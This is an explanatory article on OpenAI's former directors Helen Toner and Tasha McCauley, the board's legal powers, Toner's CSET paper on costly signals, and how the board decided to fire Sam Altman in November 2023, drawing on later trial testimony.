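# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley: the OpenAI directors linked to effective altruism, the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman, and what followed

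## Who were Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and what powers did OpenAI's board have?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley are former directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, they and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days he had his job back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Both had links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Some commentators attributed the firing to those links.

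Neither woman worked for OpenAI. They could help fire the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups because OpenAI had an unusual legal structure that put a small charity's board above the company and its investors.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. Its founders, among them Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, gave it the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They used AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than people and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. A charity can take donations but cannot sell shares, which soon became a problem. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought they would need $10 billion to develop AGI, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

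Their solution was a second entity, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) announced in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

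The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter, a short statement of principles, came before their financial stake. OpenAI stated this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

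OpenAI was still using this language in the year of the firing. Under its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for a related company, the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and the company might never make one. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, invested a further $10 billion in 2023, but neither investment gave it a vote on the nonprofit board. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not.

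A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that a nonprofit board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that one of its most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If the directors conclude that a chief executive is not advancing the mission, they may properly dismiss that person. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyers attacked his expertise on other matters, but OpenAI had already accepted in an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that its nonprofit directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, the mission and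 the public beneficiaries.

OpenAI's charter went further and said the organisation's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) compared this clause with the ordinary duties of nonprofit directors and asked what loyalty to the corporation could mean alongside it. The question is fair, because humanity cannot oversee a board or vote a director out. Apart from the state attorneys general who supervise charities, only the directors were in a position to judge whether they were serving the mission.

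### What a majority could do

OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, set the rules for hiring and firing. OpenAI attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with the California authorities. The bylaws set different rules for removing a director and for removing the chief executive.

The procedure for removing directors was very quick. Under the bylaws, the serving directors were also the corporation's "members", who had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Members could act without a meeting, vote or prior notice if a majority of all members signed a written consent, and they needed no cause to remove a director. A majority of the board could therefore remove a director who knew nothing about it until the signatures were in.

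The board could dismiss the chief executive with or without cause, subject to any employment contract. This took a simple majority of the directors present at a meeting, and the 2016 text required 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message unless the directors waived it. The board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing. But a majority that wanted to act without warning could first remove the dissenting directors by written consent, and the remaining directors could then unanimously dismiss the chief executive in writing.

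That is a reading of the 2016 rules, which may differ from the rules in 2023. They capped the board at seven directors, and OpenAI later had nine, so the members had probably amended them. Later accounts also describe majority control. During the crisis, The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described a majority's power to add or remove directors. In an analysis for the 2026 trial, Schizer said a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive.

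OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation with conventional shares and no profit cap, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation initially held 26% of the company's stock. Firing a chief executive now appears to require the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of Schizer's analysis.

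### Effective altruism and the 2017 grant

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It grew up around the evaluation of charities, and much of its money still goes to global health. Some followers give priority to risks that could affect the whole human future, especially those from advanced AI, and have founded research institutes, paid for university posts and gone to work at AI companies. EA has no membership roll, so "linked to effective altruism" can mean anything from running one of its charities to having once worked for one.

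The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky founded with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, in three annual payments of $10 million. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who together with one other director was to oversee the organisation's work on safety and governance. According to the grant notice published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the money would fund.

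Karnofsky left in the autumn of 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to found Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a conflict of interest. He invited Toner to take his place.

### Helen Toner

Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and earned a degree in chemical engineering there in 2014. She came across effective altruism as a student. After graduating, she worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and then for Open Philanthropy, where she studied AI policy and recommended grants. One grant, in May 2017, was $1.5 million to the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, for work on the governance of advanced AI. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, learning Chinese and studying AI and defence as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI.

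In January 2019 Toner became director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. A founding grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy had made CSET possible. She also took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, and from 2022 she directed both the institute's strategy and its grants for foundational research. She worked on national security and Chinese AI, mostly for an audience of officials and legislators.

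*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which the essayist John Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing, says Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her for a seat that in effect belonged to Open Philanthropy, and called it "bought-and-paid-for". He was right that Karnofsky picked her, but he overstated Open Philanthropy's hold on the seat. A reader replied under the essay that the deal for the seat had covered three years and had long expired, and Karnofsky has described it as a seat "for a few years". Karnofsky could propose a successor, but the 2016 bylaws required a majority of the directors to elect her, so no donor could pass a seat on.

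### Tasha McCauley

McCauley had joined the nonprofit board much earlier, in November 2018, about four months before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Loeber could find no announcement of her arrival, but OpenAI listed her as a director in its tax filing for that year. She is a technology entrepreneur who has also taught about AI. According to Fortune (2023), at the time of the firing she was chief executive of GeoSim Systems, a company that makes three-dimensional models of cities.

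In a video deposition that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched in May 2026, McCauley said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined. She believed that it was "oriented around its mission" and was built to withstand pressure from investors. She said its one practical weakness was that it depended on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed.

Press coverage tended to be vague about McCauley's connection to effective altruism; Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* mentioned "ties" without giving details. Her most important tie was a seat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the British charity that housed several of the movement's central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. This gave her responsibility within the movement, whereas Toner's links by 2023 were more through her past employers and her institute's funding.

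Toner and McCauley also sat together on the six-member advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, by then an independent institute. Another member of that board worked for Open Philanthropy, which by Loeber's account had supplied most of the institute's money. Loeber thought it improper for two of OpenAI's six directors to share such a commitment, because it made their votes predictable. The same reader objected to calling the institute "highly ideological". Their unpaid advisory seats are weak evidence that they would vote together, though the two did have a working connection outside OpenAI.

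### From nine directors to six

At the end of 2022 OpenAI had nine directors, so removing Altman would have required five votes. Three directors left in the next seven months and nobody replaced them.

| Date | Departure | Directors left | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | – | 9 | 5 |
| January 2023 | Reid Hoffman | 8 | 5 |
| March 2023 | Shivon Zilis | 7 | 4 |
| July 2023 | Will Hurd | 6 | 4 |

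Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said he left because of possible conflicts with his investments in other companies. The reader who corrected Loeber on the Open Philanthropy seat wrote, citing a report by the news site Semafor, that Altman had forced Hoffman out. Zilis, a technology executive and the mother of several of Musk's children, gave no public reason. She left as Musk was becoming an open critic of OpenAI, and at the 2026 trial OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as his ally on the board. When asked at the trial whether her job had included passing information to Musk, she answered "Certainly not", California Insider reported. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, was running for president. His departure is the easiest to explain, since OpenAI's founding certificate bars the charity from taking part in any political campaign.

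Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI. Altman was its chief executive and public face. Brockman, its president, chaired the board. Sutskever was the chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field. The other three, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, were independent directors, meaning only that OpenAI did not employ them. D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook. He had a possible conflict of his own, because Quora was building Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had no seat on the board, but she became interim chief executive on the day of the firing.

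The three independent directors could therefore remove Altman if they won over one of the three insiders. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the departed directors had stayed. One more director might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman. But four votes are a majority on a board of either six or seven, so it would have taken two more directors to raise the number of votes required.

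The seats stayed empty because the directors could not agree on who should fill them. Their disagreement lasted for months, *The New York Times* reported in November 2023, in an article whose summary is preserved by Gwern, a writer who keeps an online archive on the affair. Under the 2016 rules, a new director needed the votes of a majority of the existing ones, so with all six voting a candidate needed four. Neither the insiders nor the independents had four on their own. Commentators inferred that the board had split three against three, which fits the rules well, although the directors may not have divided that way over every candidate. Each appointment now mattered a great deal, because a seventh director could give either side its fourth vote. Four votes could also remove one of the independent directors.

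## What did Toner's policy paper say, and why did Altman object?

In October 2023, while the board still had empty seats, Toner and Altman quarrelled over a research paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals* was a brief for policymakers, written for her institute, CSET. One passage compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. Altman complained to Toner, and in the weeks before his firing he tried to get her off the board.

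### The paper's argument

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner asked how governments can make their intentions for AI believable and judge the intentions of others. They worried that a state could misread a rival's AI programme and escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. The risk grows when private companies, whose interests may differ from their home country's, do most of the inventing. They recommended costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its promise.

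The cost of a signal matters because a careless AI company has as much reason as a careful one to announce that it takes safety seriously, so the announcement alone does not help anyone tell them apart. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science study, starts from the same problem, that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know if listeners suspect they have a motive to mislead.

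An example with invented numbers illustrates how a cost can help. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot ready, and a six-month delay would cost either of them $100 million in lost sales. A reputation for caution is worth $60 million to each because it makes dealing with regulators and customers easier. The careful company also values the extra testing time at $70 million because it wants to avoid doing harm, while the careless company places no value on it.

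The careful company gains $130 million from waiting and loses $100 million, so it waits. The careless company would gain only $60 million for the same loss, so it releases its chatbot at once. An outsider who cannot see either company's motives can tell them apart by whether they wait. A press release about safety costs almost nothing, so both companies would issue one and the outsider would learn nothing from it.

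Waiting shows which company is careful only if *b* < *c* < *b* + *v*, where *c* is the cost of the delay, *b* is the value of a good reputation and *v* is the value the careful company places on safety itself. If a reputation for caution were worth $120 million, the careless company would wait too, and if the delay cost $150 million, neither company would wait.

CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays:

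| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promising publicly to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | Verifying AI systems continuously |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

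CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied these ideas in three case studies: military AI, governments' promises to build AI that respects democratic values, and companies that release large language models. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two examples in the third. OpenAI was therefore a minor subject in a paper mostly about states. The executive summary names no AI company, and the one-page version ends by advising policymakers to include costly signals in exercises with allies and competitor nations.

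### The comparison with Anthropic

The OpenAI example was the "system card" for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks that the company published alongside the model in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers interested in those risks had received it well. They thought it had been less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

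In OpenAI's defence, they wrote that the company had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already in wide use, which was presumably why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed safety testing. But the launch alarmed other technology companies. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to speed its products through internal review. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They added that OpenAI had drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of the people who label its data, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety controls.

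Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged Anthropic much more favourably. The company had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. They said this showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. They counted the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost, and said that accepting it had made the company's safety commitments more credible.

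The passage on OpenAI is fairly mild. It concerns how outsiders read the company's conduct and does not call GPT-4 unsafe. The passage on Anthropic is more generous than the evidence allowed. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry rather than to gain market share later. Outsiders can see a delay and perhaps estimate its cost, but they cannot infer the motive from either, because a company that held back a chatbot for lack of computing power would lose the same sales.

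Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since supported the claim about cost. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports him saying that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That is plausible, though it also flatters him. The paper's comparison was also a little lopsided, because it weighed OpenAI's system card against the company's other conduct but gave Anthropic credit for a single decision.

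### Altman's complaint and Toner's reply

Most of what is publicly known about the argument comes from *The New York Times*, which obtained an email by Altman and spoke to unnamed sources. The Daily Beast summarised the newspaper's first report in *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. According to that summary, Altman took Toner's paper as criticism of OpenAI's work and reprimanded her for it.

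Altman objected that the paper criticised OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising a competitor. He told Toner that it "could cause problems" because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's collection of data. In his email to colleagues, he wrote that any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. According to the newspaper, Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of the countries and companies developing AI.

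Toner described the paper correctly, but her description did not answer Altman's last point, which was about who had signed it. His worry about the FTC is weaker if it concerns the paper's contents. The passages on OpenAI drew on public events and criticism others had already made, so an investigator could have found the same material in the newspapers. The complaint about copyright came closest to the subject of the inquiry, and it took up only a few words in a list. Still, a hostile lawyer might have quoted one of OpenAI's own directors against the company, and Altman could reasonably have wanted to hear about the paper before it came out, given the investigation.

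The paper brought press attention to its publisher, CSET. Ten days after the firing, Axios (2023) interviewed CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, and remarked that university research centres are rarely caught up in Silicon Valley boardroom disputes.

### The attempt to remove Toner

After the reprimand, Altman also tried to remove Toner from the board, according to a *New York Times* report published within days of the firing. Two of his fellow directors have since given sworn evidence consistent with that report.

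Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Ilya Sutskever on 1 October 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, she asked whether he had talked with anyone, at the time of the article, about asking Toner to leave the board. He said he had, at least with Altman, but could not remember the specifics. When she asked whether he had supported the idea, he answered, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

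The other is Brockman, OpenAI's president, who told the jury in 2026 that he had favoured Toner's removal. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reported that he gave no reason, so his testimony does not show that the paper turned him against her. Brockman also said he had supported removing D'Angelo, another of the three independent directors, or at least excluding him from some of the board's business, after Quora launched its competing chatbot in February 2023.

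They were within their rights to want Toner gone, but under the 2016 bylaws they needed four signatures to remove her. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could supply three, if Sutskever held to the view he had expressed. Toner was unlikely to sign, so the fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley. The three could also have pressed Toner to resign, which would have been easier if she believed a majority was against her. McCauley's opinion mattered a great deal in either case.

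The most serious charge in the affair came up at the 2026 trial. Jurors heard that Altman had told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that this director said she had never suggested it. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, did not name the director, but they almost certainly meant McCauley, the only other woman on the board. The court was playing Toner's video deposition around that point, so the account probably came from Toner.

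*The New York Times* had published a similar story in December 2023, citing people with knowledge of the conversations. They said Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, but when the directors asked McCauley, she said this was false. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the story differed significantly from Altman's recollection of the conversations.

According to reporters in the courtroom, McCauley's deposition dealt with Altman's honesty more broadly. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described "buckets of concerns" about his leadership, including lies and resistance to oversight, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, later asked Altman whether he knew she had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying. Altman replied that he did "not hear" her testimony, according to Futurism. Lopatto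 and Field (2026) reported that he told the jury he felt "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, acknowledging that something went wrong but not that he misled anyone. He did not address what he had said about McCauley in either answer.

McCauley's denial is good evidence of what she thought about Toner but weaker evidence of what Altman said, because she was not the person he said it to. In the version the jury heard, he said it to Sutskever, who could not recall the details of their conversation when Eddy questioned him. Altman may also have misread something McCauley told him, which would fit his talk of misunderstandings. That mistake would have been convenient, since it supplied the support he lacked. Still, the charge rests on more than anonymous briefing, because witnesses have confirmed under oath that Altman discussed Toner's departure with Sutskever and that Brockman wanted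 her gone.

### Was it proper for a director to publish this?

Eddy asked Sutskever whether it had been appropriate for a board member to publish the article. Sutskever replied that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and called it "a strange thing for her to do". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he did not recall what the criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic.

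Sutskever also still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his testimony warrants some caution. But he was hardly a friendly witness for Altman, since he confirmed in the same deposition that in 2023 he had believed Altman was a habitual liar and had wanted the board to fire him.

Altman's objection was defensible. Directors owe loyalty to the organisation they serve, and they have ways to criticise it that nobody else has, such as questioning the chief executive in a meeting, asking for documents and, if they have the votes, replacing the management. When a director criticises the organisation publicly instead, readers may assume that the criticism rests on inside knowledge even if it does not. Praising a competitor makes the problem worse, and Toner's praise of Anthropic fed the suspicion that she favoured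 it.

In Toner's defense, she owed her loyalty to a charity, and the company's reputation mattered only as a means to the charity's mission. OpenAI's charter warned of a competitive race that would leave too little time for safety precautions. A director who believed that ChatGPT had started such a race was discussing a risk the charity had asked her to watch.

Toner was already working at CSET when she joined the board, and her job there included publishing research on AI policy. Her seat on OpenAI's board was public, and a professional biography from her time as a director listed it beside her CSET post. A study of how AI companies signal their intentions could not sensibly have left out the company that made ChatGPT. If Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had included OpenAI but softened their assessment of it, they would have misled the officials they were writing for and given them good reason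 to distrust anything CSET later published about the company.

Universities and boards usually handle a conflict like this with disclosure, advance notice or recusal. Toner could have left the pages on OpenAI to her two co-authors, for example, which would have spared her most of the trouble without much harm to the paper. That would have been prudent, but it is hard to show that she had a duty to do it. The paper revealed no confidential information and did not attack OpenAI's mission. Altman had good grounds to be annoyed and to ask for a warning next time. His grounds for removing her were much weaker, although the bylaws did not require any.

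### Did the quarrel cause the firing?

Doubts about Altman predated the paper, so it is hard to fully explain his firing as Toner removing him before he could remove her.

The clearest evidence is Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which dates his doubts to about the autumn of 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also put the period at about a year. Sutskever said he had not acted sooner because it was not feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Departures from the board changed this, the last of them in July 2023, three months before CSET published the paper.

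Toner's own account supports this. She testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any one action, led to the firing, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She also said that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter, which helped convince her that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis, who left the board seven months before the paper appeared, told the jury that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about that release. Her closeness to Musk gives her a motive to criticise Altman, but the board's complaint predates Toner's paper, so the paper cannot have influenced it.

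The order of events in October is less certain. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman tried to push her out late in the month, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. But this is her own recollection, and she has an interest in not appearing to have acted out of revenge.

At some point Sutskever told Altman, or at least let him think, that he supported removing Toner, even though he would need her vote to remove Altman. He may have thought her article was improper and had not yet settled on a plan, or he may have wanted to keep Altman from becoming suspicious. He testified that he kept his later memo from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions with the independent directors, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". His answers about Toner do not show which explanation is right.

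The quarrel could still have affected the timing, because anyone already thinking of firing Altman had a reason to do it while Toner could vote. Her departure would have left three insiders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and two independent directors, D'Angelo and McCauley. Sutskever and the independent directors could still have removed Altman by three votes to two. But the insiders would also have had enough votes to fill the empty seats, and adding one director friendly to Altman would have raised the number of votes needed to remove him from three to four.

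Sutskever told Eddy that the process before the removal was "rushed", but he attributed this to the board's inexperience and did not mention the threat to Toner's seat. The alleged remark about McCauley may have had a more direct effect, because it gave directors who were trying to decide whether they could trust Altman's word an example they could check by asking one another.

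## How did the directors decide to fire Altman?

The talks that ended in the firing began when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Toner that he was worried about how Altman managed the company. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before that conversation, and that he had not dealt with McCauley often either. Toner said in her deposition that the directors were concerned about Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

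Sutskever testified that he gave all three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, his opinion of Altman before he sent them anything in writing, and that they expressed concern. He did not specify what each of them said. He could not remember when the directors asked him for evidence. Toner gave a rough date in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that two executives had come to the board with serious allegations in October 2023. According to Gizmodo, she said the executives told the directors they could not trust Altman and showed them screenshots.

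### Murati's part

The two executives were probably Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had been unhappy with Altman for at least a year. On 30 September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints, which she apparently gave to him directly, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she did not hear them from others.

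Accounts differ on who started Murati's conversations with the board. In March 2024, *The New York Times* reported that she had approached the directors with concerns about Altman in the weeks before the firing (Isaac, 2024). In a note to staff that evening, Murati said she had not gone to the board and had only answered directors who came to her. Toner has since testified that the conversations were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", and that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

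In her recorded testimony, Murati said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Her criticism was serious, but press accounts of her testimony do not report that she asked for him to be fired.

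After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, but said it could have come from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. He got most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, from Murati, so he and Murati, the directors' two senior witnesses, were not fully independent sources.

### The Sutskever memo

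Sutskever opened his document by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever told Molo, Musk's lawyer, that he had been "pretty careful" in writing it and had tried to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He thought the right response was to fire Altman.

Sutskever was afraid the memo would leak, so he sent it only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, using a link that later stopped working. He probably showed the final version to Murati first, though he did not definitely remember doing so, and he said he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI.

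Molo described the memo as 52 pages long, but some press accounts give about 70, probably because they include a second memo. Sutskever testified that he had also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, *The New Yorker* described roughly 70 pages of memos about both Altman and Brockman. The figures would agree if the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long, but the deposition does not settle this because Sutskever's lawyers had not given Molo that memo. They said his side had never asked for it.

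Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where each claim had come from. Several claims involved other OpenAI executives, including Brad Lightcap, Jason Kwon and Jakub Pachocki. One concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check it |
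|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who had it from Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB | Murati, with screenshots | Did not ask Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Material from Murati, including her written review of Altman | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on their meetings |
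| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Was a witness himself |

Some of these claims are weaker than others. Murati could describe firsthand how Altman had treated her, and a screenshot of a message is better evidence than someone's memory of it. But the Y Combinator story had passed through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever before it reached the directors, and any of them could have changed it a little.

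When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model at issue in the dispute about Kwon, had gone through the DSB. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman had supported such a review, but he later realised he had only heard about it secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

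In the memo, Sutskever also recommended that the directors talk to colleagues including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had done so, and that he had not discussed it with the other directors. His answers show that he did little checking himself, but Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo may have made calls that he never heard about.

### The vote and the call

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported. They also removed Brockman from the board. This is consistent with the 2016 bylaws, which did not require that Altman or Brockman be told in advance.

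McCauley's reasons for signing are clearer than her part in the preparations. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a former director said in recorded testimony that she voted to remove Altman because his deception had fostered such a culture. Molo later attributed that accusation to McCauley. She took part in the talks, received the memo and signed the dismissal. She also told her colleagues that she had not made the remark about Toner that Altman had allegedly attributed to her. Sutskever's testimony does not show that she started any of these steps. He went to Toner first, and D'Angelo probably asked for the screenshots.

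Altman learned he was being fired on a Google Meet video call at about noon, California time, on 17 November, minutes before his removal took effect. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. Within half an hour, Sutskever invited Brockman to another video call to tell him about the firing. Press accounts of the trial do not record whether Toner or McCauley said anything to Altman on the first call.

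In their public announcement, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Lopatto and Field reported that Sutskever told the jury the directors had chosen those words carefully. The directors also wrote that a "deliberative review process" had preceded the decision, which made their process sound more deliberative than it was.

### How thorough was the review?

According to Lopatto, who was reporting from the courtroom, Toner acknowledged in her testimony that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story or pulled either man's personnel file. They also had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

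WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to review the firing, reached much the same conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). There is reason to read the summary with care, because OpenAI did not publish the full report and Altman was running the company again by then, but Toner's testimony supports its account of the process.

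Altman told the jury that the firing had been an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful". He criticised how the directors had handled it and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He should have had the chance to tell them that before they voted. They might not have believed him, but they would have had to answer his explanation, and they might have seen which of their examples were weak.

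Other people who dealt with the board during the crisis were also critical. Murati testified that it "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour behind it, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Although Nadella had a multibillion-dollar investment to protect and Murati had her own part in the affair to explain, their complaints match what Toner acknowledged.

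Sutskever's remark that the process was "rushed" seems to describe its last stage, when the directors went from a one-sided file to a signed dismissal without hearing from Altman. He is unlikely to have meant that they acted on impulse, because he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and Wang reported his testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence. He blamed the rush on the board's inexperience in "board matters", which seems less true of D'Angelo, who ran a company himself.

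Toner and McCauley also worked at some distance from OpenAI. Sutskever believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He did not think she had attended every board meeting in person, and he could not say whether McCauley had. He said that both seemed to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations. Directors in that position depend on insiders for information, and if they stop trusting the chief executive, they have to rely on others. This helps explain why Murati's information influenced the directors so much, but it was also a good reason for them to check that information.

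Much of the directors' case did not depend on the memo. They knew first-hand whether Altman had told them about the release of ChatGPT or his interest in OpenAI's start-up fund, and McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave the board. Lopatto understood the fund to be the main reason for the firing, though Toner said there was no single cause. The memo's weaknesses would matter less if the directors would have fired Altman over these first-hand complaints alone, but it is hard to be sure of that, because Toner also testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had moved the board forward.

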